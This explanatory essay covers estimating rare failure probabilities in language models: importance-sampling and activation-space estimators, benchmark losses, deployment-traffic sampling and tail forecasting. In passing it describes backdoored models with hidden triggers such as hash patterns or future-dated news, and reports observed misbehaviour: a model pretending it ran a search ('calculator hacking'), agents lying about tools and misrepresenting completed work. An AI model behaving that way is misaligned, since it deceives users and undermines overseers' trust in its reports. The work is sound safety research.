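Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. For each sampled prompt, it measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a Gaussian to these shortfalls and estimates the target's probability as the share of the curve at or below zero. If the average shortfall is six standard deviations, for example, the estimate is about one in a billion. The experiments used a slightly modified formula with four constants fitted to the known probabilities.

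Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It first whitens them, changing coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each sample into a part a, along one direction chosen for the target token, and a remainder b. The direction is that of the shortest whitened activation vector that would give the target the highest logit. QLD combines every a with every b, including those from different prompts, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. It estimates the target's probability as the share of combinations in which the target has the highest logit, and sorts the a values to count these without checking each pair.

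QLD helps more when a and b contribute more evenly to the failure. Wu and Hilton worked out an idealized case in which both are independent and normally distributed. For a failure with probability 10⁻⁹, their formulas imply that QLD needs about 32,000 samples if a and b matter equally and 100,000 if one matters twice as much. If only a matters, QLD needs a billion, as many as plain sampling.

### Which estimates came closest?

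Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of exactly zero would cost infinity. To avoid this, they passed every method's estimates through a curve of the form a·p̂ᶜ + b, with constants chosen to minimize the loss. When scoring a target, they left it out of the fit. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

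| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On the four-layer model, the best method, MHIS, was useful but imprecise. Its loss of 1.48 equals the loss from guessing 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high, on every target. The constant guess did as badly as guessing 5.3 times too low, or 36 times too high, on every target. It stands in for plain sampling, which would have returned zero for nearly every target.

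ITGIS did better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the two larger ones, though only very narrowly on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The results on icl fit that explanation, since continuing the pattern correctly requires relating the final letter to the earlier ones, and MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On spanish, ITGIS did better, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 1.77 for QLD and 2.19 for MHIS. On hex, no method did much better than the constant guess, which had a loss of 2.48; the best was MHIS at 2.08. No single method was reliable on all eight distributions, even though they all have the same simple form. The choice of D thus affects how well developers can estimate the penalty, as well as which failures it covers.

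The methods would work differently as penalties. Reducing an ITGIS or MHIS estimate amounts to adversarial training, as with any penalty based on importance sampling. GLD's estimate is a smooth function of the average shortfall and its spread, so gradient descent could lower it directly. But it could do so by making the shortfall more uniform on ordinary prompts while leaving the rare failing ones untouched. GLD is thus the easiest of the four to train against, but it is also the least accurate and probably the easiest to lower without fixing anything. QLD falls between GLD and the importance sampling methods. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but leveled off below theirs, so its remaining error comes from treating a and b as independent.

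### When underestimates cost more

The fitted curve isn't available in training, because its constants come from the true probabilities. This matters most for ITGIS and MHIS, which often find no failing prompt for the rarest targets and return zero. In the benchmark, the constant b replaces those zeros with a sensible guess, but in training a zero would leave the penalty with nothing to reduce.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without this correction. They replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of losses that stay finite at zero:

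$$B(p,\hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up the penalty at every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, errors of the same factor in either direction get nearly the same penalty, and with ε = 0 and α = 2 the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Multiplying each result by p^(α−2) makes a tenfold error count about equally at every level of rarity. The whole measure is called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. An optional weight makes the rarest targets count more.

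Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) is a new estimator based on splitting, an older technique that breaks one very rare event into a chain of moderately likely steps. GA-AMLS applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It runs the model on 65,536 prompts from D, records the final activations, whitens them, and models them with a distribution that has heavier tails than a bell curve. Each activation's score is the target's logit minus the highest rival logit, so the target overtakes its rivals when the score reaches zero.

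The algorithm then starts with 2,000 of the recorded activations and keeps the 40% with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 2,000 again and moves each copy at random for 900 steps, following the fitted distribution but rejecting any move that drops the score below the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. At 40% per round, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, and the algorithm never needs a prompt that fails.

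Average losses over the eight distributions, with ε set slightly differently for the two values of α, were as follows.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |

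The importance sampling methods fell from first place to last, largely because some of their estimates were zero. With α = 1.5 and the ε used here, a zero estimate for a target with probability 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 330, while a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3. That gap depends on ε, so the table doesn't measure how much worse MHIS is in absolute terms. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results, so the two benchmarks test slightly different versions of QLD.

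The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS depends on α. QLD consistently overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS's estimates are centered closer to the truth but vary more across targets, and a few are far too low. At α = 2, an estimate a thousand times too low has a loss of about 990, compared with 6 for one a thousand times too high, so a few severe underestimates determine the average. This ranking held over nearly the whole range when Parulekar and Liu varied ε by four orders of magnitude.

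A developer who stops training once the estimate falls below a threshold has good reason to prefer QLD, because an underestimate could end training while the failure remains. QLD's bias also matters less if the developer penalizes the logarithm of the estimate, because an estimate that is always ten times too high has the same log gradient as a correct one. But QLD's error grows as failures get rarer, so its estimate would fall more slowly than the true probability, and the training signal would understate the model's progress. This reasoning has not been tested in training, since Parulekar and Liu, like Wu and Hilton, only estimated probabilities.

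The benchmark is unreliable for the rarest targets. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about 4.3 times in 2³² samples, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. Its advantage is concentrated among the rarest targets. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 18 and QLD a loss of 108 on targets that appeared 5 to 19 times, but on those that appeared at least 2,000 times, GA-AMLS had a loss of 89 and QLD a loss of 15. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target, which would be a serious obstacle for a penalty that developers have to recompute throughout training.

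### Activations that no prompt produces

Extrapolating from activations changes the support of the distribution. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so they can produce only finitely many final activations. GA-AMLS fits a continuous distribution over the whole 512-dimensional space, which gives that finite set probability zero. Strictly speaking, the estimate is therefore entirely about activations that no prompt in D produces. It is informative only if the real activations are distributed roughly like the fitted distribution.

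QLD has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the caps distribution, every prompt starts with either "He" or "She". Suppose part a of a model takes large positive or negative values only after "He", part b does so only after "She", and the model outputs the target only when both are large and positive. The two parts are uncorrelated because the positive and negative values cancel out, but they are never large together, so the true failure probability is zero. QLD would pair an a from a "He" prompt with a b from a "She" prompt and count the result as a failure.

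A penalty based on that estimate would sacrifice ordinary performance to remove a failure that D cannot trigger. This might still be useful, because some prompt outside D, such as one in which both people scream, might produce the same combination, and a penalty averaged strictly over D would ignore that failure. But the developer can't control which activations that are impossible under D the estimator includes, and has no simple way to find out which of them correspond to real prompts. Parulekar and Liu describe this gap as a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods.

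The probability assigned to extreme activations also depends on the curve the analyst chooses to fit. In a test on 12 hex targets with the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the fitted distribution's tails were and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. These made up 92% of estimates with a bell curve, 8% with their default setting, and none with the heaviest tails. The same change made little difference on the colon and english distributions. For hex, then, the analyst's choice of curve could decide whether a penalty registered a failure at all, even though D and the model stayed the same.

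The Alignment Research Center argues that fixing this by allowing only activations that some prompt produces would defeat the purpose. Every estimate would then be the exact failure probability for some distribution of inputs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a function on N inputs fails on exactly one of them and a 50% chance that it never fails, and it is computationally hard to tell which case holds. A sensible estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to real activations can return a positive estimate only by including the failing input, which nobody can find, so it has to return zero.

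Allowing impossible activations is also risky. A network might check whether its activations are consistent with one another. The check always passes on real inputs, but the estimator would predict that it sometimes fails, so the estimate could have little to do with how the model behaves. The Center therefore suggests using summary properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, without specifying a complete distribution.

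### Estimating what nobody can find

These difficulties are worth accepting because some failing prompts can't be found by any feasible search. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and failure means outputting one particular hash. With the 48,262 tokens in the benchmark's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹³·⁷ prompts of 20 tokens and only about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so around 4 × 10¹⁶ of these prompts should produce each hash. Yet finding even one for a given hash would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Gradients don't help, because SHA-256 is designed to give similar inputs unrelated hashes. ITGIS and MHIS would return zero, although the true probability is almost certainly very close to 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

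The interesting case for a penalty is a model that behaves well unless the hash of its prompt begins with, say, 100 zero bits. Under a uniform distribution, its failure probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰. Testers can't trigger the failure, but an estimator that uses the model's internals could in principle detect the branch that causes it, and training could then remove that branch. Hilton adds that one might specify the prompt distribution D implicitly, for instance as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". Nobody could sample from this distribution, but an estimator that doesn't need samples might still be able to use it.

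No existing method can do this for a trained language model. GLD and QLD model only the end of the network, and working through the earlier layers is hard even when the input tokens are independent. The Alignment Research Center gives a two-layer example. The first layer outputs its input x along with h(x), where h is a complicated yes-or-no function that returns yes half the time. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. An estimator that describes one layer at a time can't keep track of the link between x and h(x), so it treats the two results as separate coin flips and estimates the probability of outputting 1 as one half. To get the right answer, it would have to detect that both layers perform the same computation.

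The Center has since turned to networks that have no such learned structure. In his talk, Hilton described a single-layer network with random Gaussian inputs and the task of estimating the probability that every output neuron is active at once. The estimator goes through the neurons one by one, keeping a polynomial approximation of the distribution. It improved faster than sampling as the researchers gave it more computation, and they proved that it improves at least as fast. The comparison treated one polynomial term as equal to one sample, although a term takes more computation. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 follow-up by Wilson Wu and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which extends sample-free estimation to wide networks with random weights. Its method can beat sampling, including on some low-probability events.

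These inputs are vectors of Gaussian noise, which are even simpler than random tokens, and the networks are untrained. Hilton conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, some method based on the network's structure can estimate it equally well, provided someone points out the relevant structure. He also said his group had not demonstrated this for realistic transformers, where training creates a great deal of structure to find.

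### The widest distribution

If such estimators did work, a developer would no longer need a D that produces failures often enough to sample, and the natural choice might be the widest D possible. A uniform distribution over tokens includes every trigger that fits its length, including any that a deceptive model has picked for itself. Wu and Hilton say that using such a wide distribution requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. Otherwise, harmless models would appear dangerous because they respond oddly to strange prompts.

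Because the uniform distribution covers so many prompts, it gives each one a tiny probability, about 10⁻⁹⁴ for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Each further token lowers this by 4.7 orders of magnitude, so a particular 1,000-token document has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰. Using realistic token frequencies helps somewhat. A 20-token prompt whose tokens each have a frequency of one in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is 34 orders of magnitude higher than under the uniform distribution but still far too low for sampling to find that prompt.

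Sensible prompts are also a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose, as a rough guess, that 30 of the 50,000 tokens would continue a sensible text at each position. Then the fraction of 20-token prompts that make sense is (30/50,000)²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁵. Under a uniform distribution, a model that failed on all of these prompts and no others would have that same failure probability. A model that failed on one nonsense prompt in a billion, and never on a sensible one, would have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. The second model would therefore be penalized as the worse one, with a failure probability more than 55 orders of magnitude higher. Even a perfect estimator would produce this ranking, because the problem is how the distribution weights prompts. Any benefit on sensible prompts would have to come from generalization, which neither benchmark tested.

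Testers can already bound a model's failure probability on a wide distribution by plain sampling. For example, they could put random tokens in front of a fixed request and check the answers. If n independent samples contain no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ drops to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. This bound requires no access to the model's internals and no assumptions about how it works. With 2³² samples and no failures, the bound is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But there are 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prefixes, so a model could satisfy the bound and still fail on 7 × 10⁸⁴ of them, and an attacker would need only one.

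Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the prompt distribution D. This model would mostly produce prompts that read like real text, but their search methods would need changes. ITGIS is defined only for independent tokens, and MHIS would have to rerun the generative model to score each proposed token replacement. The Alignment Research Center points out that GLD and QLD would work unchanged because they only need samples.

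## What does a sample of deployment traffic cover, and what does it leave out?

Developers whose models already have users can sample the prompts people send instead of inventing realistic ones. Such a sample weights each kind of prompt by how often it occurs in use. If the model fails with probability p on a prompt from this traffic, a billion such prompts will produce about p × 10⁹ failures, so reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ prevents about 900 of them. If the failure probability on random tokens falls by the same factor, we can't infer from that how many failures users will encounter.

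Under this weighting, if all failures are equally harmful, the penalty coefficient λ is the harm of one failure, measured in the same units as the ordinary loss on one prompt. Under any other distribution, the penalty would overweight some failures and underweight others relative to the harm they cause in use.

A traffic sample can also trigger failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, which the company calls calculator hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an automated audit of the model's replies to ordinary past conversations would have revealed this before release. A tester writing difficult prompts would have had little reason to look for it.

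### Public logs and private samples

WildChat is a public log of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face to users who agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations. People who accept those terms probably discuss sensitive matters less often than other users do. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that, in a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, roughly 67% had at most two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of similar size from 2023, comes from a chatbot demonstration and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. It probably includes many people who were trying models out rather than relying on them.

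Developers have much larger and more recent samples, which they rarely share because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To predict how a new model would behave, they picked user messages at random from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of failure. Here, D is the distribution of these shortened conversations, and only the final reply comes from the model under test.

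The same procedure works with WildChat, and OpenAI could compare the resulting predictions with what its models later did in production. Predictions from recent private traffic were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44, a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for data two to three years old. But in six categories, Sheahan and Carroll found multiplicative errors about 37 times larger than in the others. These six mostly concern agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. A public log can therefore be a fair substitute for D in ordinary chat but a poor one elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell where it is reliable without the private data.

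### Failure rates in production and on hard prompts

Developers publish failure rates more often for prompts chosen to be difficult than for a sample of deployment traffic. Williams and colleagues report both rates for the same models and categories. Their difficult prompts also come from production, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The table shows how the rates changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

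| Category | Failures per 100,000 production replies | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 24.1% → 29.4% |
| Sexual content | 69.4 → 53.0 | 5.4% → 6.6% |
| Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 → 5.5 | 5.1% → 7.2% |
| Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% |

GPT-5.1's failure rate on hard self-harm prompts was about 1,300 times its rate for self-harm in production. For sexual content, the ratio was only about 125, so no single factor converts one kind of rate into the other. The order of the problems also differs between hard prompts and production. Sexual content was GPT-5's most common failure in the table's production column, but the model failed more than four times as often on hard harassment prompts as on hard sexual-content prompts.

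Results on hard prompts and in production can even differ on whether a model has improved. Failures involving violent wrongdoing fell by almost half in production, while their rate on hard prompts more than doubled. Extremism failures became far more common in production, though still very rare, while the hard prompts produced none from either model. In the 13 comparisons where a production rate changed by at least half, the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 and replayed traffic in 12.

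Replayed traffic predicted the exact rates for GPT-5.4 only about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was closer for 11 of 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed by at least half. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 failures per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2.

The difference between the two kinds of rate is easier to see if we write the production rate for one topic as a product:

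$$\text{failures per reply} = (\text{share of prompts on the topic}) \times (\text{failure rate on those prompts}).$$

Hard prompts roughly measure how often the model fails on a kind of message, using unusually difficult examples, but contain no information about how often such messages occur. That frequency can be very low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain indications of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a model failed on a tenth of the messages in the first group, those failures would make up one in 100,000 production messages.

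That report also compares an October 2025 update with the August version of GPT-5 on both scales. On the hard conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health emergencies, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65%, 65% and about 80% in production. It did not publish the production rates, so readers can't tell how many unacceptable replies remain.

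The larger gains on two of the hard sets may come partly from how OpenAI built them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that these prompts center on cases existing models handled badly, and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. If we choose prompts because the old model failed on them, almost any new model will look better, even one that fails just as often on other prompts. A penalty averaged over such a set would also be biased toward problems developers already know about.

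Hard prompts provide far more failures to learn from than a random sample of traffic does. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten with signs of psychosis or mania, whereas OpenAI's hard set has more than a thousand such conversations. False alarms are also a problem for rare topics. If a classifier catches every one of the 0.01% of messages that matter and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, ten of every eleven flags will be mistakes.

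### Whose prompts are missing

A sample called "production traffic" usually covers only part of that traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through the API (which other companies' software uses to access the models), the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, and others have technical ones. Unless similar prompts appear elsewhere in the sample, a penalty can affect the model's behavior on the excluded prompts only through generalization.

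If a fifth of a company's prompts come through excluded channels and nothing like them appears in the sample, then ε in the earlier bound K·p_D + ε is 0.2. Even a perfect score on the sample then guarantees only that the failure probability over all prompts is at most 20%. The real figure is likely to be far lower, but the sample doesn't establish that. The excluded prompts probably also differ from the rest, since a person who opens a Temporary Chat may be asking about something they don't want recorded.

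Small groups of users can be missing by chance. If speakers of some minority language send one prompt in ten million, a sample of a million prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of theirs. A larger sample would include their prompts but still give them little weight. Failing on every prompt from this group would add 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability p, the same as failing on one in ten million prompts across all users, even though the product would be unusable for the whole group. A developer who objects to that has to give the group more weight, and then p is no longer the failure rate per prompt.

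Traffic also changes over time. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in user behavior may not explain all of the variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period for breadth, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better predictions. Anyone sampling traffic for a penalty has to make the same choice between a long window, which includes seasonal topics and older habits, and a short one, which matches next month's prompts more closely.

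A sample of past traffic leaves out future requests, whatever window it is drawn from. A new tool brings new requests, and people try harder tasks when a model gets better. Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once its prompt contains news from 2032 is an extreme case, because convincing 2032 news cannot appear in a log from 2026 unless someone invents it. That failure would get no weight in the log, even though its trigger would appear in ordinary traffic every day once 2032 arrived.

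### When the prompt includes tool outputs

In a simple chat, the prompt is the conversation so far. An agent's prompt also contains files, web pages, error messages and the results of its previous actions, and a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls. A penalty on an agent's next action has to average over prompts that include all of this.

Recording these contexts is easier than replaying them. When a new model calls a tool, something has to respond, but the original website or database may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that developers want to measure. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, all with a surviving copy of the code the agent had been working on. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation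 of each task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator worked without extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator could consult the original conversation, the saved code, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Guessing would give 50%.

The same prompts can give very different failure rates when the software around them changes, and this mismatch can matter more than a mismatch in what users ask. To separate the two effects in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its real behavior. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and production systems. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the text of the prompts was a fairly good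 guide to failure rates.

Agents create another problem for training, because the gradient formula for the mean penalty assumed that D does not depend on the model's parameters. For an agent it does, since each action helps determine what the agent reads next. The developer can restore the assumption by freezing the recorded contexts and training only the next action, but then D contains only situations that the old model reached. For example, if the old model always asked before deleting files and the new one sometimes doesn't, the sample might include the moment before a deletion but would not show what the new model does after deleting something it needed.

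Long conversations raise a related problem even without tools. OpenAI says the signs of danger in sensitive conversations are subtle and sometimes spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk. If a developer shortens the histories to save computation, each remaining message may look harmless, and the penalty will treat a dangerous conversation as a safe one. Even complete histories rarely repeat, so each long conversation in the log has to represent a great many others that were not sampled.

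### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose none of these gaps exist and a million prompts, drawn independently from the true distribution, produce no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. That still allows 3,000 failures in a billion prompts. To lower the upper bound to 10⁻⁹, the developer would need three billion prompts without a failure.

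The bound gets weaker if the detector misses some failures, doubling to 6 × 10⁻⁶ if it catches only half of them. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. A million prompts from a single week may include many copies of the same few requests, and would then provide much less information than a million independent draws.

Finding unfamiliar failures takes more data than counting familiar ones, because an audit may not notice a pattern from one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type of failure that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new types, they could rule out only types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. For a single known failure that never appeared, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 1 in 233,000. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating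 deployment* (2026) that its experiments could not be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures.

Stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, can lower the limit for known topics. The developer samples one part of the traffic more heavily and multiplies the failure rate measured there by that part's true share of traffic. Suppose a classifier can find all the messages that indicate suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI puts at 0.05% of the total. If the model handles 100,000 of these without a failure, the failure rate on the topic is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the topic's contribution to the overall failure probability is below 0.0005 × 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Reaching that bound by random sampling would take 200 million replies. The classifier still has to process about 200 million messages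 to find 100,000 relevant ones, but this may take much less compute than generating and grading replies. Stratified sampling is a form of importance sampling that doesn't require the probability of each prompt, which a log doesn't contain. It doesn't help with failures on topics that the developer hasn't thought to separate out.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

So far, each prompt has received only one reply. A failure may be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare, or because the model seldom produces it even on those prompts. The failure probability, the sum of D(x)·f(x), combines the two, so it may not show which is responsible.

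Suppose two models each fail on deployment traffic with probability 10⁻⁶. Model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a 10⁻⁶ chance of failing each time it replies to any prompt. Testing a million prompts with one reply each would have a 63% chance of exposing either model. Testing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replies each would still have a 63% chance of exposing model B, but only a 0.1% chance of exposing model A. Sampling more replies per prompt helps only when failures are rare among the replies to a given prompt.

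The two models also call for different kinds of training. Model B has a nonzero elicitation probability on every prompt, so a penalty could act on any sample of traffic, provided the estimator can measure such small values. With model A, there is nothing to penalize unless the sample contains a failing prompt. Model A is easier to exploit once an attacker finds such a prompt, though, because it works every time, whereas an attacker would have to ask model B about a million times for each failure.

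In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without adding jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. They also recorded each model's reply when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
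|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per prompt would therefore miss most of the requests that these models can answer harmfully. The second column may be somewhat too high, because it is very sensitive to errors by the model that judged the replies. If that judge wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Its error rate was probably lower than that, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo.

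Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt in a traffic log would take far too much compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling over replies instead of prompts. They took the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing, which made harmful replies more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The average count of harmful replies, with importance weights to correct for the alteration, estimates f(x). These estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

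The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has. Angell and colleagues used it only for measurement, but a developer could in principle use the same weighted replies to estimate the gradient of f(x), and so apply a penalty on prompts where ordinary sampling would find no failure.

They then tested how much the exact wording of a prompt matters by having another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the most harmful rewrite, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The lower figure is uncertain because the estimates rest on about a thousand weighted samples, and plain sampling of 10,000 replies could not confirm a probability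 that small. The higher figure is much easier to verify, and plain sampling of the riskiest rewrites quickly produced harmful replies.

A finite log can therefore lead to a severe underestimate of the rate of harmful replies. If users chose equally among the original question and its 25 rewrites, at least 0.7% of replies would be harmful, but an estimate from a log containing only the original would be about one in a million. Measuring the elicitation probability of each logged prompt more accurately would not correct this, because the dangerous wording is missing from the log.

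### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can use elicitation probabilities to extrapolate from a small sample of prompts to a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its forecasts on the idea that some prompts that haven't yet caused a failure are closer to causing one than others. If the highest elicitation probability keeps growing as the sample gets larger, a developer can estimate how high it will be after many more prompts.

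They define the worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. To forecast it from a smaller sample, they first give each prompt a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log f(x)),$$

which rises with f(x) and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S(ψ) becomes a straight line at high scores:

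$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. The score that one prompt in n should exceed comes from setting S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Converting back to a probability p_n gives −log p_n = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a). Since a is negative, the negative logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts, and had probably never seen a failure, would learn that one of the next 100,000 was likely to fail a tenth of the time.

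To test these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used requests for harmful information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. In most of the experiments, f(x) was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling replies. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The baseline was a log-normal method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

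They also forecast two other quantities. The behavior frequency is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
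|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all sample sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples helped, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. It therefore tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

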